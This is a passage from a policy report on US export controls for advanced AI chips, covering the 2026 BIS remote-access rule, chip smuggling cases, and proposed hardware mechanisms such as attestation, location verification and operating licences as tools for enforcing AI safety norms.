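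The rule also applies after delivery. If a data centre begins serving a restricted company above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, which needs a licence even though no chip has moved. Data centres that already served such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain one. The rule gives the United States a continuing legal claim over how the owner uses the chips, although the government still needs a way to discover violations.

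The one exemption is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops. Katten advises companies to check before relying on it because, according to the rule's introduction, operators serving these systems will need a licence after 90 days.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports on the products, quantities and parties involved. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a similar licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. Foundries must also check who designed the chips they make,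 so that restricted companies cannot have their own designs made at a foreign factory.

BIS has threatened consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, including restrictions on their exports to the United States, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The largest gap is that the rule does not cover computing power a Chinese company rents from a data centre in the United States, because nobody has exported the chips. The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, would address this only by letting cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

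### What 12 million TPP can train

At 15,832 TPP each, 758 H100s are enough to cross the threshold, and it takes fewer of the newer chips. The TPP scores below come from *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, except for Rubin's, which is calculated from Nvidia's figure for 8-bit arithmetic.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
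| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia Rubin | at least 140,000 | at most 86 |

Because BIS set the limit in TPP, it does not loosen as chips improve.

If the H100s average 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, each performs about 3.96×10¹⁴ operations a second. A year has about 3.15×10⁷ seconds, so 758 of them would perform

758 × 3.96×10¹⁴ × 3.15×10⁷ ≈ 9.5×10²⁴ operations.

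That is just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Reaching the former US reporting threshold of 10²⁶ would take more than ten years, and a training run of 5×10²⁶ would take more than 50. The new limit is therefore far below what a developer needs for a frontier model.

But TPP limits the speed of computing, not the total amount. A customer that stayed just below the threshold for two years could complete 1.9×10²⁵ operations, and one that did most of its training with 8-bit numbers might reach that total in a year. The match with the EU threshold depends on the assumptions and is probably a coincidence.

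One reason to set the limit so low is that a customer could split a sensitive project across several clusters. Tang and Tran report that experts in their working group considered a split across about ten, which might force regulators to set the limit ten times lower than the size of project they wanted to catch. Cloud companies would also need to compare payments, identities and patterns of use across accounts, and most of the people they examined would be lawful customers. Privacy therefore becomes harder to protect as the limit falls, even if ordinary research still uses far less computing power than the limit allows.

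### The dispute over legal authority

It is unclear whether BIS had the power to issue all of this rule. In 2009 it advised that cloud computing was not subject to export controls, because the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology. It repeated this advice in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

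The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over remote access. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026), but it has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had campaigned for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. BIS now calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls".

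The BIS argument is more convincing for new shipments than for chips already abroad. Shipping new chips to another country is clearly an export, and export law has long allowed the government to ask what a buyer will do with the goods. It is much harder to find an export when a data centre in Malaysia takes on a new customer for chips it has owned for two years. BIS covers that case by defining a change of use as a transfer, and a court might reject that definition.

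BIS has also reinterpreted an older rule. Since 2023, companies have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says the rule has always covered a data centre abroad if a single company headquartered in China uses more than half of its computing power, and it advises violators to report themselves. In BIS's view, a company that followed the 2009 and 2014 opinions may therefore have been breaking the law for three years.

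Congress may settle the question of authority. According to Eastland, its leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. None had become law by then. The AI Overwatch Act contains provisions on remote access and would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act would tighten limits on chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to track chips sent abroad.

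### Smuggling cases and the price of a server

The controls have not kept restricted chips out of China. On 3 December 2026, Huang, by then reinstated, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He said it happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Huang had a reason to place the smuggling far from his company, but he also had a strong reason to deny it altogether, so his admission is good evidence that it happens.

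In the Supermicro case, US prosecutors allege that a single scheme involved about $2.5 billion worth of servers. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has a US list price of a little over half a million dollars. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy nearly 5,000 servers, with almost 40,000 chips between them. Even if these chips were no faster than H100s, together they could complete a training run of 5×10²⁶ operations, enough for a frontier model, in about a year. The defendant denies the charges, and even if the allegation is true, the servers may have gone to many buyers.

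Taiwan brought its first criminal case over AI chip smuggling in May 2026, after investigators raided 12 locations, according to The Next Web.

Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China are very uncertain. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Researchers can extrapolate from known cases, but the result is imprecise because they have to guess how many cases nobody has detected. They can also compare a country's chip imports with the data centres operating there, which is imprecise too unless they know how many chips the data centres contain.

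Even by CNAS's median estimate, the H200 decision of January 2026 would have permitted sales of up to about seven times as many chips as smugglers had moved in a year. This suggests that government policy can matter more than smuggling.

The Next Web reported in June 2026 that a B300 server cost about $1 million on China's grey market, nearly twice the US list price, and attributed the increase to the crackdown. Chinese companies would not pay that premium if they could get the servers as easily as American companies can, so the controls do make access more expensive. However, buyers with enough money can still find sellers.

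A company that pays twice the price gets half as many servers for the same budget. At the rate of growth in training compute that Heim and Koessler estimated, having half as many servers sets it back about six months. This estimate is rough, because a developer might be unable to buy tens of thousands of chips at any price, or it might increase its budget. Smuggled servers also come without Nvidia's support or repairs. Huang has said that this makes smuggled data centres a dead end, but buyers are still paying $1 million a server.

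Closing one route can also increase demand for another. Tang and Tran expect that if governments restrict rented computing power, more companies may turn to hardware, including smuggled hardware. Chinese AI companies were already trying to reserve capacity in overseas data centres before the November rule, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). The rule could therefore raise grey-market prices and smugglers' profits.

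### DeepSeek's chips

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the best-known test of whether the controls have worked. In December 2024 it released V3, a language model that competed with leading American models. DeepSeek stated in its technical report that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, using about 2.79 million chip-hours, excluding earlier research and experiments. Chinese companies could lawfully buy H800s until late 2023.

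Others suspected that DeepSeek had many more chips and had obtained some of them unlawfully. In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H100s. In June a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s despite the controls. Nvidia replied that, according to its review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Neither the official nor Nvidia published evidence that outsiders could check.

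These accounts conflict less than they seem to. DeepSeek could have trained V3 on 2,048 H800s while owning tens of thousands of other chips for research and serving customers. A developer's report on one training run is weak evidence of how many chips the developer has in total.

How the controls failed depends on which chips DeepSeek used. If it relied on H800s, the 2022 rule failed because BIS had chosen the wrong technical limit, which it corrected a year later. If it relied on smuggled H100s, the limit was adequate but enforcement was not. In both cases, the controls did not stop a Chinese company from training a model close to the frontier of its time, though they probably made the work harder. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

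The November 2026 rule would not have stopped V3 either. A customer that rented 757 H100s, just below the threshold, could use 2.79 million chip-hours in about five months. The rule is better suited to stopping Chinese developers from doing today's much larger training runs.

### How much would carry over to safety norms

The controls show that one government can get companies in several countries to refuse an entire class of customers. TSMC and Nvidia stood to gain from selling to China, but US law kept their best chips out of open trade there for four years. A coalition that wanted to deny chips to a country outside a safety treaty could use the same legal methods. This would probably delay that country's developers and raise their costs, though some chips would probably still get through.

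The November rule requires suppliers to check their customers' customers and data centres to seek permission before serving certain clients. A safety regulator could in principle keep these duties and replace the nationality test with the safety audit that Sastry and colleagues suggest for customers of very large clusters.

A safety test would be much harder to apply than one based on where a company has its headquarters, which a supplier can usually look up and which seldom changes. A safety audit requires experts who can examine the developer's models, and its result may be out of date within months. BIS has already struggled with simpler conditions. Tang and Tran doubt that it could verify compliance with the terms of the H200 licences once the chips were in China, where buyers could redirect them or hide the real user behind another company.

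For many safety purposes, export law also applies to the wrong developers. A company that trains models in an American data centre needs no export licence for its chips, however it uses them. Congress would have to pass a different law to set conditions for those developers.

Unstable rules are a more serious problem for conditional supply than for denial. A state that only wants to slow a rival can change its rules often and still cause delay, but a promise of supply can influence developers only if they trust it. A data-centre company that prepared for the AI Diffusion Rule in early 2025 would have spent money to meet conditions that never applied. In November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) began a one-year suspension of another rule, which extended controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies.

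The changes often had little to do with how buyers behaved. President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. If a trade truce can postpone a national security measure, a developer has reason to doubt that the government would treat safety more consistently.

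An agreement between several governments might be more stable, because no single government could change it at will, but the controls may have made such an agreement harder to reach. China called the November rule "economic coercion", and allies have been wary too. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, report that a French government commission criticised even the 2023 US executive order on AI, with its reporting duties and customer checks, for reinforcing American dominance. They also point to the slow start of nuclear inspection. The United States first proposed international control of nuclear material in 1946, and the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency took effect 11 years later.

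## Checks built into chips after the sale

US officials enforcing the November 2026 rule depend on suppliers and operators to tell them what happens in foreign data centres. Several proposals would get evidence from the chips too, and a few would give a government something it could still withhold after delivery. These proposals use hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in a chip or its low-level software that report on or limit the chip's use.

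### Attestation

Most of these mechanisms start with attestation, a signed statement from a chip about its identity or the software it is running. The manufacturer puts a different private key in each chip, a very large number used to produce signatures. A matching public key lets anyone check those signatures but not produce them. A valid signature therefore shows which chip a statement came from and that nobody has changed the statement since.

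Nvidia describes how its own monitoring service does this. A small program on the server, called an agent, queries the GPU for measurements of its low-level software and settings. The GPU signs the measurements, and the agent sends them to an Nvidia verification service. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia recorded when it built the software, and reports a pass or a fail. The check runs once a day or whenever the operator requests it.

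Attestation lets an auditor confirm that a data centre holds the chips its owner declared. The dummy servers alleged in the Supermicro case, for example, would have had no key to sign with. But the auditor has to trust Nvidia, which controls the keys and the reference values.

A more ambitious check would cover the work a chip does. Some chips contain a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or change. A developer could use one to prove that a particular safety test ran on a model and gave a particular result, without showing anyone the model. This would extend chip-based enforcement to safety testing, about which ordinary chip records reveal almost nothing. An expert would still have to judge whether the test was any good.

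This use is not ready for frontier models, which need many chips at once. According to work cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the protected environments on GPUs did not yet cover computations spread over several chips, though Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would.

### Location by signal delay

A chip that can sign messages can also help to show where it is. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within

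200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km.

The time a chip takes to reply to a landmark limits how far away it can be if the signal travels over fibre, though it may be much closer because network equipment and indirect cable routes add delay. A landmark in Kuala Lumpur that got a reply within 10 milliseconds could rule out China, whose nearest province, Hainan, is about 1,900 km away. Hanoi is little more than 100 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within about one millisecond to rule out China. Using several landmarks can narrow the area further, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

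Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best. A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel that distance and back. This accuracy is usually good enough to identify a country but too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

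The method is cheap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a study by Brass and Aarne, who estimated that several dozen landmarks would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives a higher estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy of 100 to 500 new servers costing about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. Even the top of that range is only about the US list price of two dozen servers with eight B300 chips each. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s with servers rented from Google, so it might not need dedicated landmarks.

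Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another option, in which systems regularly check whether their neighbours are still present. This shows that a group of machines is still together, though not where it is, so anyone who wanted to move one machine unnoticed would have to move the whole group.

Location checks can help enforce a ban on moving chips to a particular country, and a treaty body could use them to check a list of declared data centres, but they can't show who is using a chip. When a Chinese company rents computing power in Malaysia, the chips are where they should be, so location checks would do little to enforce the November rule. A missing reply doesn't prove that a chip was smuggled, because it might be broken or switched off, so an official has to follow it up.

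### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's own version of these checks is a free service called Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia first described it as an opt-in service that would help data centres keep their GPUs running. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported, citing an Nvidia official, that it would also estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers.

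The service collects data on power, temperature, faults and use. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so customers can see what it sends, and says the agent cannot change anything on the host computer. TechSpot notes that the service cannot disable GPUs either. If Nvidia saw a chip in a forbidden place, it could still report the chip or refuse further sales.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. CBS News reported in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* that these companies would have to use it to verify which chips they had and where, for audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. Its stated aim was to help with "the complex issue of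 possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. A single frontier training run on H100s would use about that many, and CNAS's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 is higher, at 140,000. Nobody outside Nvidia has checked the company's figure. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no start date and did not say which models the requirement covers. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia did not disclose any penalty for refusing.

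The tool monitors Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but supports attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. An auditor would therefore have to rely on weaker evidence for many chips already in use.

The requirement may also miss some of the usual smuggling routes, because a rule for neoclouds does not cover distributors that never run a data centre. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor in a third country, which relabels the chips, ships them to China and disappears.

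### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would replace this voluntary arrangement with a legal duty on chips sent abroad. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. It would require some way of verifying that an exported AI chip has not gone to a forbidden destination, but it leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists four kinds:

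- audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- certification by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips
- location checks by signal delay
- any other mechanism the department approves

The deadlines have lengthened since the bill's introduction. The table compares the original terms, as reported in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), with the version Huizenga offered for the annual defence bill in June 2026 (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

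| Duty | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year, and optional |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years, then yearly for three years |
| Requiring stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if the department finds them appropriate | Optional, within two years of a study |

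If Congress passed the June terms in December 2026, basic checks would become compulsory by December 2027, but the first stronger ones might not follow until late 2030. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, also objects that the bill requires only "periodic" audits. An operator that knows the date of an audit can prepare for it, which is why nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits.

Under Huizenga's amendment, the department could record the location and user of every covered chip abroad. Sastry and colleagues suggested an international chip register for much the same purpose, and Rehman wants the record to be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. The department could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness. It would not have to require kill switches, limits on where a chip works, or physical changes to hardware. Chips inside the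 United States would be exempt, so officials would learn nothing under the Act about the American data centres where many frontier developers train their models.

By 4 December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker who had to approve adding it to the defence bill, and he did so on 3 December, according to people who spoke to Eastland. They said the text had changed little in the negotiations. Congressional leaders had not yet released it, and both chambers still had to pass the defence bill.

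The main technical objection to the Act has weakened. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) repeats the phrase in arguing against the bill. But according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could certainly comply. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster says it put nothing in writing. Still, Nvidia requires foreign customers to install location software, so it can hardly claim that location checks are impossible. It can still argue that nobody has shown they work reliably across millions of chips.

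### Time-limited operating licences

Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act could reveal that a chip was in the wrong place but would not stop it working, whereas an operating licence could. The licence would be a short file, signed by a regulator, that named a chip and an expiry date. The chip, or the software that controls it, would check the signature with the regulator's public key and run normally until that date. After that, the chip would slow down or stop until the operator installed a new licence.

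A simple 2023 version of the idea puts the check in the driver, the software through which a computer uses its GPU. Chipmakers already sign their drivers, so this would need little new hardware. Regulators would inspect large installations and renew the licences of those that followed the rules, while small buyers could mostly skip the inspections. The chip would not need an internet connection, because an operator could carry the licence file into an isolated network by hand.

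Other versions put the check in the processor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes small security blocks designed by James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, controls an essential part of the chip and holds a usage allowance. When the allowance runs out, that part stops working until a new licence refills it. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

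A scheme from the research organisation RAND would instead cut an unlicensed GPU to 1 per cent of its speed. A training run that takes 146 days on 100,000 H100s would then take 40 years. RAND compares the scheme to Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features of processors they already have.

Licences could help enforce almost any norm, provided that someone detected breaches by other means. They would also close the gap in Suleyman's proposal, because the regulator could refuse to renew licences for chips already sold as well as block new orders.

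The penalty would take effect only when the developer's current licence ran out. With 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed, a developer with 90 days left could complete about 3.1×10²⁶ operations, three times the old US reporting threshold. A seven-day licence would limit it to about 2.4×10²⁵. Shorter licences strengthen the threat, but an error or a political dispute at the licensing office could then halt data centres within a week, including those that run software for hospitals or power companies.

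Everyone who depends on a licensed chip has to trust whoever holds the signing key. Petrie and his co-authors suggest spreading that power across a group of governments by requiring approval from all or a majority of them. No government requires operating licences for AI chips yet, but Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require them for advanced processors, according to Infobae. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues called remote enforcement through hardware highly speculative.

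### Checking a training run

A licence does not reveal what a developer is training. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check this, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* summarises. His method builds on proof-of-learning, an earlier method by Jia and colleagues.

1. During training, software on each chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the model's weights and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if even one weight changed. It keeps the hash or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
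2. The developer keeps its own record of the run, including the snapshots and the data used between them.
3. Inspectors choose a sample of chips, read the hashes and ask the developer to account for them from its record.
4. They repeat short stretches of the training to check that each snapshot really leads to the next. They do this on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, because the developer does not want to hand over its model.

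Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If an undeclared run used a tenth of a company's chips, a sample of 50 would miss all of them only about one time in 200. If the run used one chip in a hundred, a sample of 50 would miss it about 60 per cent of the time, and inspectors would need to sample about 300 chips to reduce that to 5 per cent. These odds assume that inspectors have a complete list of the company's chips, so the scheme needs a register.

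Repeating part of the training would also be manageable. For a run of 5×10²⁶ operations, repeating a thousandth would occupy 1,000 H100s for about 15 days.

Unlike records of chip-hours, the hashes would help test a large company's claim that it used its chips only to serve customers, because a model's weights change during training but not while it answers questions. The developer's record would also show what data the model was trained on, which could help enforce a ban on training with dangerous biological data.

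No working system exists. Shavit left the design of secure and efficient protocols to future research. Inspectors would also have to trust the software that takes the snapshots.

### A second processor that checks the first

Petrie and his co-authors combine many of these functions in a design they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. It adds a "guarantee processor" and seals it with the AI chip in a secure enclosure. All instructions and data entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can count operations, keep hashes of the training data and block work that breaks a rule. The system is "flexible" because governments could agree on new rules after the chips were in use.

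FlexHEG could enforce limits on the size of training runs more directly than any method that relies on bills or power use. It could also account for all the operations a data centre's chips performed, which would provide evidence that something had not happened, such as the training of a model above a threshold. It would do less for norms about behaviour, which are hard to express as calculations.

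The designers propose publishing the guarantee processor's design so that rival governments can inspect it. Each government would still have to trust that the factory had built the published design and added nothing. The designers are confident that some variant is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and to enforce simpler rules. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the guarantee processor would slow the main processor.

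Petrie and his co-authors also think that fully automatic enforcement on the chip probably isn't feasible, partly because countries would see it as violating their sovereignty. A government might accept a chip that kept records for inspectors but reject one that followed commands sent from abroad.

### Which mechanisms exist

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working systems or prototypes. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means a mechanism is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means nobody has a clear way to build it. The ratings come from a review of published work, not from tests, and the paper took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

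| Mechanism | Norm it could help enforce | Who or what must be trusted | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation with existing commercial systems | Limits on who holds chips | The chip's maker | Near-term |
| Location by signal delay | Bans on moving chips to certain countries | The chip's maker and the landmarks | Near-term in software |
| Attestation of a model's tests or training | Testing and training rules | The protected part of the chip | Requires R&D |
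| Operating licences enforced in hardware | Any norm, if someone else detects breaches | Whoever signs the licences | Requires R&D |
| Verification of training runs | Rules on the size and content of training | The snapshot software and the chip register | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Limits on training and some uses | The guarantee processor and its factory | Requires R&D |
| Joint approval of each training run by several parties | Treaty limits on training | The parties that hold the keys | Speculative |

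Most of the mechanisms that could be deployed now are outside the chip, such as billing records, power monitoring, inspections and the suspension of cloud accounts. In cooperative data centres, software has identified AI training from power and network use with 95 per cent accuracy. A treaty between rivals would need mechanisms that work without cooperation, and according to the paper these are the least mature.

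The paper cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that the mechanisms a treaty would need most would take 18 months to 4 years to research and develop, then about 4 years to become widespread enough. If the leading chip companies started at the beginning of 2027, the mechanisms would be in place between mid-2032 and early 2035. Much of the deployment time is spent waiting for new chips to replace old ones, and better engineering can't speed that up much.

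Another proposal would let each chip exchange data at full speed only with an approved group of chips, and at less than one gigabyte a second with any other chip. Copying one H100's memory to a chip outside the group would then take at least 80 seconds, compared with about 0.18 seconds over NVLink. This limit would once have prevented anyone from combining many small groups into a frontier cluster. But developers have found ways to train with far less communication between chips, and have trained models with 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. The paper rates limits built into chips as speculative.

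Nobody has shown that any of these mechanisms can withstand a determined owner who physically has the chip. The paper therefore recommends a standard like that of nuclear inspection, under which tampering should leave evidence that inspectors can find.

### The backdoor dispute

In 2025 China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether functions of this kind could give the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia denied that its chips allowed such access, and in August it published a statement that it summed up as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The company's chief security officer argued that building backdoors and kill switches into chips would be "a gift to hackers", according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026).

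The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law similarly argues against the Chip Security Act, saying that compulsory security mechanisms could create new vulnerabilities and that location checks may be unreliable on a large scale. It cites as a precedent the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government design that encrypted phone calls but gave the authorities a way to decrypt them. Only one commercial phone included the chip, and political support collapsed.

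Supporters reply that a location check is unlike the Clipper chip. Transformer explains that it requires neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. It reveals only roughly where a chip is, and leaves the data on the chip private. Petrie adds that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the company's processors already contain the key the check needs. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points to the bill's statement that nothing in it requires a kill switch. The Foundation for American Innovation accepts that software checks are less robust than protections designed into hardware, but thinks they would be enough to deter large smuggling operations, which would have to deceive the system about thousands of chips at once.

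The supporters are right about location checks. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence helps their case because its read-only agent, whose source code is public, reports on chips but cannot switch them off. Nvidia's objection is much stronger against operating licences, which are kill switches by design. Signing licence files offline makes the licences workable on isolated networks, but someone else still decides whether a data centre may keep running.

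Location checks could also be a first step towards licences. The Chip Security Act provides for studies of stronger mechanisms, and Foster, who co-sponsored it, already plans to propose licences. A foreign buyer who accepts that today's function is harmless may therefore still worry about the next software update. Chinese officials also have reason to worry about the checks themselves, because their purpose is to tell the US government where the chips are, and no technical reply can remove that concern.

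### Plan A and mass surveillance

The other dispute is about privacy. Under Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would agree to slow AI development and verify each other's compliance through chips. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the plan's main rules. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Data centres that trained AI would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs, and would have to be able to prove what code they were running. Eventually, software on the chips would let either government halt their work at any time.

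Alexander reports that several critics called this an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". He replies that governments already regulate many industries this way. His main comparison is with addictive medicines such as Xanax, whose manufacturers and pharmacies register and undergo inspections without turning the country into a police state. He argues that AI chips should be easier to regulate because fewer and larger companies make them. He estimates that the chip industry is more heavily regulated than about half of American industries, and that Plan A would raise that share to about 95 per cent.

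Private computers would mostly be unaffected. An H100 costs about $40,000, so ordinary laptops and phones do not contain such chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. If production of those devices were on course to double, Plan A would consider limiting it or redesigning the devices' chips so that they could not train AI.

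Alexander also argues that people already accept more intrusive monitoring. For example, banks check whom their customers pay, and OpenAI's staff debated whether to tell the police about a user who later committed a mass shooting. He notes that the Trump administration introduced several comparable chip rules in January 2026 with little protest. But those rules were conditions on selling certain chips to China, whereas Plan A would cover every large data centre in both countries and eventually many elsewhere.

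His reply is a good answer to the claim that registering chips amounts to watching everyone. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre without learning anything about the people who use the models running on them, and Plan A would even stop AI companies from keeping records of consumers' conversations. The comparison with medicines is less reassuring than he suggests because, as he mentions, pharmacies record each sale to a patient in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. A chip regime would avoid such records only if it covered large buyers but not the people who use their models.

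The rule that data centres must prove what code they run comes closer to what the critics fear and to Schneider-Joseph's privacy objection. A data centre can prove that it is running an approved program without revealing what its users type. But if the regime also covered how people used that program, someone would have to look at their conversations.

Another concern is that two governments could use Plan A's halt function to stop the computing that other countries' companies and public services depend on. The plan's designers want to offset this power by sharing computing power with other countries and making AI companies publish their research, so that no single company or state gets far ahead. Alexander is less confident, and concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt only the parts of the plan that concentrate power, such as its ban on training new models with public weights.

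## Hardware vendors as enforcers

Most checks built into chips depend on the company that designed the chips. Nvidia holds the keys used for attestation on its chips, decides which sales to make and can refuse to repair a server. A government that wanted to enforce safety norms through chips would therefore probably start by giving orders to Nvidia and its competitors, as Suleyman proposed in 2023. The results would depend on how much a vendor can find out about its customers and how much it loses by acting on that information.

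### Kraakman's conditions

Legal scholars use the word "gatekeeper" for a third party who can prevent someone else's wrongdoing by withholding a product or service. An accountant who refuses to certify false accounts, for example, can stop a company from using them to sell shares. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold such people liable for misconduct that they did not commit but might have prevented. He set four conditions for the strategy to succeed:

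1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer do not deter it.
2. Gatekeepers have too little private incentive to prevent it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever alternatives the market offers.
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Governments can usually penalise domestic developers directly, so the case for using chip vendors as gatekeepers is strongest abroad.

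A chip vendor has a harder job than an accountant, who reads the accounts before signing them and comes back the next year. The vendor hands over the chips before the buyer has trained anything on them, so it must either predict misconduct or check for it later. Gilson (1990), who applied the gatekeeper approach to lawyers and strategic lawsuits, also asked whether clients would let their lawyers play this role. A client who dislikes a strict lawyer can hire another, and a large chip buyer may likewise be able to switch vendors.

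### Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case tests whether a vendor can detect a simple violation, the movement of restricted chips to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to the Chinese company Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. The purchase figure comes from Bloomberg's review of trade records. At the US list price, that sum would buy about 9,000 B300 servers with some 70,000 chips. Megaspeed probably bought older models, so this estimate is rough.

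Shipping restricted chips to China without a licence was clearly illegal, and investigators want to know whether Megaspeed did so. But Senator Maria Cantwell complained that, despite warnings, the Commerce Department had still let Chinese companies rent the chips, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, its agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed the chief executive, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.

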